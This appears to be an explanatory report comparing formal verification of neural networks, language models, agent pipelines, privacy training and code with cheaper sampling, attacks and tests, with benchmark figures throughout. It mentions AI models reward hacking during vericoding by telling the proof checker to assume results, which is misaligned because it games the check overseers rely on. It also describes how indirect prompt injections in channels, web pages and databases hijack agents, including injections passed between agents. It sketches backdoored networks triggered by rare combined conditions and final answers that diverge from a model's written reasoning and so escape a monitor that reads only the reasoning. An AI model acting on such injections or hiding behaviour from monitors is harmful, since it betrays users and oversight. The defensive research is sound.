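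The comparison also has to include the compute needed to produce the explanation. For a network trained on 10 billion examples, that could be as much as 30 billion runs of the network. If the explanation answers only one question, sampling with the same compute could measure a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 20%. If it answers 10,000 questions, the compute per question falls to 3 million runs, and sampling could reach that precision only for events with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 or higher. The crossover point for trained networks will therefore depend on how many questions each explanation can answer.

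A harder test would resemble the danger more closely. One group could train a network to misbehave only when several conditions hold at once, each common in the training data but never all present together. A second group would receive the weights and the explanation but not the conditions. If its estimate of misbehaviour were close to the true figure, without anyone having found an input that triggers it, reading the weights would have achieved something that ordinary sampling could not with the same amount of compute.

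Failure would be harder to interpret. The matching sampling principle is only a claim that a good explanation exists, so a failed search can't refute it. But researchers can test ARC's bet that finding explanations takes a feasible amount of compute. They can train small networks of increasing size and compare the compute used to find explanations with the compute used for training. If the ratio of search compute to training compute rises steadily with size, the crossover point will recede as models grow, and sampling will have the asymptotic advantage. ARC needs simple worked examples to start measuring that ratio. One of its researchers writes in ARC's research overview that continued failure to find such examples would be "a huge red flag".

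## Can proofs about a network beat attacks on it?

An attack searches for an input on which a network misbehaves. Finding one shows that the network is unsafe, but even many failed attacks don't prove that it is safe. A verifier tries to prove that no input in a stated set breaks a property, which is a stronger claim than any estimate of average behaviour, including one from cumulant propagation. For small control networks, verifiers can now usually prove or disprove the property within seconds. For image classifiers, proofs require a large loss of accuracy or a lot of computing, and proofs about language models have so far covered only narrow questions.

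### How a verifier works

The property researchers study most is *local robustness*. A classifier is locally robust at an image it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every image within a distance ε. Usually, each pixel value may change by up to ε, independently of the others. An ε of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 steps on the standard 255-step brightness scale.

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show the method. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and its output is

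y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose y is the score of a wrong class and the right class always scores 2.5. The property holds if y stays below 2.5. An attack might try x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which gives y = 2, and then search for a higher value. It would find none, because 2 is the true maximum, but the failed search would not prove that no higher value exists.

The verifier that needs the least compute tracks an interval for each unit. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2. This gives an upper bound of 4 on y, which is too loose to prove the property. The two units can't both output 2, because the first needs x₂ = 1 and the second needs x₂ = −1, but separate intervals can't represent this constraint.

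A method called CROWN does record it, by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. When v lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(v) is at most (v + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound is better, but still above 2.5. The verifier splits the problem according to whether x₁ + x₂ is positive. If it is not positive, the first ReLU outputs zero, and the line for the second shows that y is at most 2. If it is positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits again according to whether x₁ − x₂ is positive. When both are positive, y = 2x₁, and when only the first is, y = x₁ + x₂. In both cases y is at most 2, so the three cases prove the property.

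This procedure is called *branch and bound*. It always reaches an answer given enough time, but 300 undecided units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, verifiers that scale to large networks usually give up this completeness. They never verify a false property, but they often return "unknown".

Loose bounds also get worse with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some of the tighter bounds inside a network with intervals, which moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. Memory is the other practical limit, because a verifier must store its bounds as well as the weights. Spreading the weights over two GPUs cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

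Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof rewrites 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, as a question about a network. Until recently, this also suggested that verification takes exponential time in the worst case, because 3-SAT does under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so the lower bounds that relied on it are no longer supported. Verification is still NP-complete, and an algorithm that is faster in the limit may be as impractical as the "galactic" algorithms for matrix multiplication. The latest verifier competition took place in July, so its results cannot reflect the new algorithms.

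### What verifiers can settle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Ten used a machine with one 24-gigabyte graphics chip. In the main track, time limits ranged from 20 seconds per question for small text classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines line-based bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table shows some of its results.

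| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
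| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is nearly 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but in some of its questions only one pixel can change. The lattice networks have just two inputs. The designers of the three benchmarks in the middle of the table also removed images that a simple verifier could handle, so those rates understate how many ordinary images a verifier could settle.

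The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads. Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies uncertain quantities. If a number lies between −1 and 1, its square can't be negative, but a verifier that treats the two factors as unrelated allows any product from −1 to 1. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes tighter bounds for these products. One competing tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But the designers of these questions had removed most images with known attacks, so a faulty verifier could have reported every property as true without anyone noticing.

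The competition included a low-compute baseline called SuperSimple, which ran on a machine without a GPU. It runs a standard attack, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting cases as branch and bound does. SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It settled 149 of 150 questions on malware classifiers, leaving at most one for branch and bound to settle, but only 92 of 186 on the collision-avoidance networks.

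An attack can also miss violations. One benchmark of 60 questions contains violations that its designers hid from standard attacks. SuperSimple found none of them, while the winner found 45. Verifiers often run attacks too, so case splitting may not explain the whole difference. But a developer relying on the standard attack would have wrongly concluded that those networks were safe.

A more careful search can do much better when a network has few inputs. SobolBox, another entrant, samples points evenly across the input space, refines the most promising ones, and treats a failed search as a proof. In 204 cases, no other tool contradicted the resulting verdict, and all but one of these cases involved networks with five inputs or fewer. The organisers penalised SobolBox for two wrong answers, both on image generators. If occasional mistakes are tolerable, a search like this is a serious alternative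 to a proof on networks with few inputs.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these tools' results are therefore weaker than a certificate that a separate program can check, which the organisers hope eventually to require. Many verifiers also use exact arithmetic in their proofs, while the network runs on rounded numbers, so an input very close to the boundary could satisfy the proof and still fail on a particular machine.

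Engineering has moved the crossover point a long way. When researchers first tried to verify the collision-avoidance networks, some questions took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, among seven tools. Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, did not exist then. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, and it settled only 56 fewer questions than the winner. Building a good verifier used to take years of specialist work, which was one reason to prefer a baseline that took less work.

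### Certified against adversarial training

Developers can train a classifier to make proofs about it easier. The six classifiers in the next table come from one such method, which trains on a mixture of attacked images and interval bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved that no change within the radius alters the answer. The last column adds the images on which the verifier ran out of time, so the true accuracy against a perfect attacker must lie between the last two columns.

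| Images and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
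| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

*Adversarial training*, the usual alternative, attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Testers then measure its accuracy under attack, which can only overstate the true figure, since a better attack might succeed where theirs failed. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had passed 70% accuracy under attack at radius 8/255 by 2024, with more than 90% on ordinary images. They are much larger than the certified networks and had far more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Still, a developer who wants a proof at that radius gives up more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

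Which networks do better depends on the strength of the attacker. At 8/255, the certified networks cannot score above 37%, even if every input on which the verifier timed out is safe. A new attack would have to cut the adversarially trained networks' accuracy roughly in half, from 70%, before the certified networks overtook them. Adversarial training is the better choice for anyone who doubts that such an attack exists. But a developer who needs a guarantee against every future attack within the radius can't rely on the 70%, because none of it is proved.

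At the smaller radius of 2/255, making the network wider raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy by almost six points. The share of timeouts rose from 6.58% to 14.33%. The wide network may be more robust, since the upper limit on its robust accuracy is higher, but the verifier could not establish that. Verification did worse on the wider network, whereas a method with an asymptotic advantage should do better as networks grow. However, two widths are too few to establish a trend.

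Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Across the six networks, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, running for about 35 days in total without answering them. The competition used 60 questions from this set, more than half of them slow or previously unsolved. The winner proved 27 and refuted 11, while SuperSimple refuted 11 and proved none.

This kind of guarantee covers only small changes to particular images. A photograph taken in fog or from an unusual angle may lie far outside the radius, which is an example of Dickson's specification objection.

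### A cheaper certificate from noise

*Randomised smoothing* uses sampling to get a certificate, and it works on a network of any size because it needs only the network's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed its standard form in 2019. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much whatever the network does.

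If the noise on each pixel value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least p, then the vote stays the same for every change of length less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

If σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the reasoning behind the 3/N rule shows with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives R ≈ 0.95. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε makes a change of length about 55ε, so the certificate covers a radius of about 4.4/255 when measured like the radii above. For an image with 150,528 values, as in the VGG-16 questions, the same R covers only 0.6/255.

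The sampling limit is severe here too. Doubling R without changing the noise would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ copies, even if the network labelled every one correctly. Doubling the noise also doubles R, but the network is less accurate on the noisier images. The certificate also applies to the vote, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to run the network many times for each answer. But the computation per run grows no faster than the network does, and no bounds accumulate from layer to layer. For large networks, this method is often a better choice than an exact proof if a small, known chance of error is acceptable.

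### Proofs about language models

A language model has far too many possible inputs to check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box and must never be wrong would, in the worst case, need to query essentially every input. It proposes verifying sets of prompts with a structure that a program can exploit, such as those matching a simple pattern. Limiting how much a model's output can change for any small change of input is less promising, because the limits become too conservative over many layers and make attention less sharp than the model needs.

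*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by fixing the prompt and verifying the responses. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the possible responses form a tree. BEAVER repeatedly takes the most likely unfinished response and runs the model once to get the probability of each possible next token. A separate checker, such as a toxicity classifier, labels each finished response acceptable or not.

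If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 60%, the unacceptable ones 25% and the unfinished ones 15%, the chance of an acceptable response must be between 60% and 75%. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky when that chance is below 90%, so BEAVER could stop here and certify the prompt as risky.

The tests covered five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, and compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On 300 prompts designed to elicit toxic text from the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER certified 279 as risky and the sampling verifier certified 34. BEAVER ran the model an average of 511 times per prompt, while the sampling verifier ran it 2,328 times. Across all five models, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky in the toxicity test, but only 1.2 times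 as many in a test of insecure code.

The sampling baseline was at a disadvantage because its answers also had to be certain, whereas an ordinary statistical test allows a small chance of error. Drawing 20 responses of up to 32 tokens takes at most 640 runs of the model. If the true rate of toxic responses were 10% or less, fewer than one test in 100,000 would find ten or more toxic responses among the 20. Llama's rate averaged at least 76% on these prompts, so ordinary Monte Carlo sampling would have flagged most of them with about as much compute as BEAVER.

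Rare failures, where sampling is weakest, are also hard for BEAVER. It explores the most likely responses first and stops when no unfinished response has a probability above a set tolerance, here 0.1%. The many unlikely responses that remain can together hold a large share of the probability. On the toxicity prompts, an average of 21.5% of Llama's probability was left unresolved. With that much unresolved, a certificate can show that a prompt is risky, but not that its failure rate is below one in a million. "Safe" in these results means only that at least 90% of responses are acceptable.

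Wadhwa and colleagues also limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, and they acknowledge that the search grows very rapidly with longer ones. At these lengths, BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. A 2026 method by Nazeri and colleagues gives only a lower bound on the probability of harmful output, so it can prove a model unsafe but never safe. In Wadhwa and colleagues' tests, it also certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did.

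A developer can use BEAVER to support broader claims by sampling prompts and verifying each one exactly. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts that combined requests for private email addresses with adversarial instructions. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky for every model. This claim is statistical, so it has the usual limit that sampling can miss rare kinds of prompt.

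A more distinctive use of BEAVER is to check whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. For each of two reasoning models, the team took written reasoning that contained a draft of secure code, then verified the distribution of final answers. BEAVER certified the answers as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

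### Proofs built on an understanding of the network

A proof could also be shorter if its author knew how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on a one-layer transformer, now only of historical interest, that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained it from 151 random starting points and applied 102 proof strategies to each trained model. Each proof gave a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all possible inputs, which a local robustness proof does not.

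The models solve the task by paying much more attention to larger numbers and then copying the number that gets the most attention. A brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs without using this explanation. A shorter proof uses part of it to show that checking sequences with at most three distinct numbers is enough. The shortest proofs use more of it and replace parts of the model with simple approximations. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

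| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Using representative sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Using most of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for tightening sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further reduces the operations by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Among the shorter proofs, the guarantee was tighter when the simplified description matched the model more closely. But testing the model on 5,000 random inputs would estimate its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so the proofs are worthwhile only for someone who needs certainty.

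The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves small, patternless errors. Suppose 10,000 errors of size 0.01 add together. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 1. A proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for all of them being the same, which gives a total of 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified several matrices that the model multiplies together. Simplifying the product directly caused only a small error, but simplifying each matrix separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers.

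If Gross and colleagues are right, understanding a deep network better won't be enough to make worst-case proofs practical. They suggest aiming for typical-case guarantees instead. ARC, which funded their work, now attempts something close to this with mechanistic estimation.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove something narrower, that a finding about how a model processes one input holds for every input in a small neighbourhood around it. The paper certified properties of the attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, taking about a second per example in the first layer. On one measure, the certificates scored higher than a baseline that combined an attack with 200,000 random samples. The test used only five inputs, and a certificate about attention in an early layer does not yet guarantee anything about what the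 model will write.

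## Do provable guarantees on code, data flow and privacy beat tests and filters?

Proofs about a language model's weights have so far covered only narrow questions, but developers can also prove things about the ordinary software around a model. The program that carries out an agent's plan, the algorithm that trains a model and the code that a model writes are all easier to specify than good behaviour in a conversation. Proofs compare better with tests and filters in these three cases, although the drawbacks of using proofs differ a lot between them.

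### Separating instructions from data

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker puts text that looks like instructions into emails or web pages that an AI agent may read. A filter tries to recognise and remove this text. Other baselines mark outside text as untrusted, or repeat the user's request after it. All these defences rely on a model's judgement, and attackers who adapt to them defeat many of them.

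In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system that limits what outside text can affect. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send Bob a message. The *privileged* model receives this request and a description of the tools, but nothing from the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. The *quarantined* model reads the channel and returns an address, but it cannot use tools. If a message in the channel says to delete the user's files, only the quarantined model reads it, and the program contains no step that deletes anything.

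An attacker might still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and with who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against the developer's policies. A policy might, for example, forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted message.

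CaMeL therefore guarantees that outside text cannot add an action to the plan and that no tool call breaks a stated policy. The agent may still do the task badly, and an attacker may still mislead it in ways the policies allow.

### The price in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 further tests that combine those tasks with attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL allowed none of the 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks. Two less strict designs, SecureClaw itself and an earlier system called Progent, restrict what the agent may do with its tools but let it plan as it goes. Each completed 59 ordinary tasks, but Progent allowed at least 20 attacks.

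Most AgentDojo tasks suit CaMeL, because an agent can plan them completely before it reads anything. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of the 97 require a change of plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require one and also contain helpful instructions from outside sources, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The table shows their results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

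| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 57.0% | 20.6% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 58.3% | 52.6% | 16.9% |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 58.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 11.7% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 25.0% | 16.1% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 36.7% | 33.0% | 1.1% |
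| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's zero in the last column means little here, because its agent completed no tasks and so gave attacks little chance to succeed. Two of the filters were almost as useless, because they could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. The third rarely interfered with ordinary work, but when it detected an attack, it discarded the whole web page or email, including the parts the agent needed. DRIFT had the best balance of security and usefulness. Like CaMeL, it plans in advance, but a second component can approve changes to the plan.

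Whether a defence is worth its price depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Let u₀ and u₁ be the shares of ordinary tasks completed without and with the defence, and a₀ and a₁ the shares of attacks that succeed. Suppose a completed task is worth v, a successful attack costs c, and a small fraction q of tasks meet an attack. The defence then pays for itself when

q · c / v > (u₀ − u₁) / (a₀ − a₁).

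For DRIFT, the right-hand side is 15.0/19.5, or about 0.77. If one task in 1,000 is attacked, a successful attack has to do more than 770 times as much harm as a completed task does good. An agent with access to a company bank account could easily pass that threshold, but one that only looks up restaurants probably would not. CaMeL's threshold on these tasks is 2.5, but an agent that completes none of them is no better than having no agent.

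A policy's strictness matters as much as whether software enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two enforced policies on AgentDojo. The first blocks any consequential action once the agent has untrusted text in its context, and the second allows or blocks actions based on where the data came from. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time under the first and 0.9% under the second, compared with 3.1% for a filter on tool calls. But agents completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the first policy, compared with 62.5% under the second. Most developers would accept a 0.3-point increase in attack success for an agent that completes nearly twice as many tasks.

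### Stronger models help both sides

A stronger model writes better plans, so CaMeL should reduce task success less as models improve. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with groups of agents in which an orchestrator assigns work to specialists. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL on every agent cut the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

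Undefended agents have also become harder to attack. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on them succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 1.5% with Fable 5. With GPT-5.5, all 949 attacks failed, so CaMeL could not lower the rate further. By the 3/N rule, that result excludes success rates above about 0.3%, but only for attacks like those in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large red-teaming exercise in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model.

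For a model like GPT-5.5, the crossover point therefore depends on how often adaptive attackers would succeed, which the benchmark cannot measure. If CaMeL would stop all of their attacks, a 13.4-point loss of completed tasks puts the threshold for q · c / v at about 2.7 if attackers would otherwise succeed 5% of the time, and about 27 if they would succeed 0.5% of the time.

### Where the guarantee stops

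A guarantee that holds for each agent may not hold for a group of agents. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments, an orchestrator took text from a database and included it in a request to a second agent. Both agents ran CaMeL, but the second agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and followed an instruction that an attacker had left in the database. Across the five models, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded passed from one agent to another in this way. The team also proved that any such group is vulnerable if one of its tools returns untrusted data and its agents are free to pass results on.

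Their solution gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The software blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version, but it lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planner must not see what is on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program that allows for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with four on AgentDojo, and the agents used 1.88 times as many tokens as undefended ones. In the best published result, the protected system retained 57% of a frontier model's performance. Of 109 tasks that an undefended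 Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do, it completed 62 in at least one of five attempts. It completed only 31 on the first attempt, so achieving 57% in practice requires someone to be able to tell which of the five attempts worked.

Attackers could not add steps to these programs, but they could alter a page so that the quarantined model misreported the screen and the program took the branch they wanted. Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of double-checking the screen, and attacks got past both. Policies are also hard to write in this setting, because a rule can refer to an action like "send email", but the effect of a click depends on the page.

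A similar problem may explain the results in *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command line. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attacks, although Progent cut completed tasks by about two-thirds or more on three of the four models with data. A command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a rule that lets an agent use it restricts very little. Other adaptations might do better.

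CaMeL's design allows for stronger checks, and Nikolaou and colleagues add one that examines the whole program before any tool runs. Software called a model checker searches every path through the program for one that breaks a rule, such as "nobody disconnects a computer from the network without approval". If it finds one, the planner receives that path and tries again. This avoids running a long plan that would fail at the last step. But the check can reject some safe programs, because it assumes a loop might run any number of times.

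### Privacy for the most exposed person

Models can memorise parts of their training data. In a *membership inference* attack, somebody tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training set. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible trained models,

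Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about a single record, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. The formula directly limits membership inference. An attacker's chance of correctly identifying a record that was in the data is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that chance is at most about 0.27%. With ε = 8 and the same false-alarm rate, the multiplier is almost 3,000, so the limit is above 100% and excludes nothing.

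The standard algorithm for training with this guarantee is DP-SGD. At each step it caps the influence of every training example and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so researchers have proposed many heuristic defences that keep more accuracy but offer no proof. Some hide how confident the model is, and others train a second model to imitate the first without giving it the private data.

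Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, compared five such defences with DP-SGD on small image classifiers. The classifiers are now dated, but the study shows how easily an average can mislead. On an undefended classifier, an attack with a 0.1% false-alarm rate identified about 4% of the training images overall, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. A defence that published one person's record and protected everyone else's would look excellent on average.

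To measure the risk to the most exposed records, the team planted 500 unusual images in the data, such as pictures with the wrong label. They trained 64 models with each defence, each on a random half of the planted images, and adapted the attack to the defence where they could. The defence that had looked most private on average, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, was the second worst on this test. The attack identified 72.2% of the planted images in that defence's training data.

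Aerni and colleagues also tuned DP-SGD as carefully as its rivals. At 91% accuracy, it leaked less than a fifth as much as any heuristic defence of similar accuracy. At 88%, it leaked a tenth as much as the best of the five heuristics, which was also slightly less accurate. But DP-SGD reached these accuracies only with very little noise, which left its formal ε above 3,000 in one case and above 100 million in the other. Values that large guarantee nothing, so DP-SGD won only as a heuristic. At about 92% accuracy, it no longer protected the exposed records well.

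For language models, a meaningful guarantee is possible but still makes the model less useful. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2. Google judged it about as useful as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If somebody's address appears in ten sequences, the limit for the address rises to ε = 20, where e^ε is almost 500 million.

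The cheap baseline for language models is to filter out personal records and duplicates before training, which protects only the records the filter finds. Developers could compare it with DP-SGD by planting unusual records in the training data, as Aerni and colleagues did. Such a test requires training dozens of models, which is realistic for a small model that a hospital fine-tunes on patients' notes, but not for a frontier model.

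### The falling price of verified code

Formal proofs about software have existed for decades, but they took too much work for most programs. The standard example is seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system). Its proof shows that the code meets a formal specification, which also rules out crashes, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code and that the proof took around 20 person-years, compared with a little over two to design and write the kernel.

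Testing takes far less work than proof but can't cover every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years. By the 3/N rule, a million random tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about three in a million. That may be enough for a program that sorts photos, but not for a kernel, because an attacker will search for inputs that fail.

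In *vericoding*, a language model receives a formal specification and writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on thousands of such tasks in three languages. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the proof checker's error messages between attempts.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
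|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus pass routine parts of a proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof itself. Verus programs must also handle details such as numbers too large for the machine to store.

On an older and easier benchmark, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. Models only have to restore missing hints in an existing Dafny program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can repair a faulty specification or work across a whole code base.

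AI systems have since started to do both the proofs and the surrounding engineering. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reported that an ordinary coding agent, given one whole lemma at a time, worked better than earlier systems built specially for proofs. Two months later, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reported a proof for xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the machine code. AI agents did the work in 102 days for less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the rent for some cloud machines.

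People still wrote 6,058 prompts, about 60 a day. Many were only instructions to finish a particular proof, but the long ones contained design decisions, such as which abstraction to use. If one person had supervised the agents full time, the labour would come to a little over a quarter of a person-year, about a seventieth of what seL4 took. This comparison is very rough because the two kernels and their proofs are different. The agents read 174 billion tokens, so a flat-rate subscription may cost much less than the computing behind it.

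### Specifications become the main expense

Cheaper proofs lower the crossover point at which verification beats testing, but the gains shrink once the specification makes up most of the cost. Suppose writing a specification takes $50,000 of expert time and the proof costs $1 million. Verification is worthwhile if it prevents more than $1.05 million of damage that testing would not have prevented. If AI lowers the cost of the proof to $10,000, the crossover point falls to $60,000. A further tenfold reduction, to $1,000, only lowers it to $51,000.

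A program can also be proven correct and still do the wrong thing if its specification is wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that changed when it was translated from another language. The translation errors come partly from how the team built the benchmark, but developers who ask an AI to write specifications could run into the same problem.

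One ordinary test would expose the empty list, so tests are still useful after a proof because they check whether the specification matches what people wanted. Bursuc and colleagues hid some unit tests from the models for this purpose. They also had to block reward hacking, such as models telling the proof checker to assume a result.

These benchmarks measure how often a model can produce a proof. Finding the point where verification starts to beat testing would require giving two teams the same budget and the same informal request, having one verify its program and the other test its own, and then counting the bugs that attackers find in each.

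### Conditions that favour a guarantee

CaMeL, differential privacy and kernel verification each guarantee a property that people can write down once and use many times. CaMeL's central rule, that outside text may not add actions, fits in one sentence and applies to every task. One formula states the guarantee of differential privacy. A kernel's specification is long, but millions of devices can share it.

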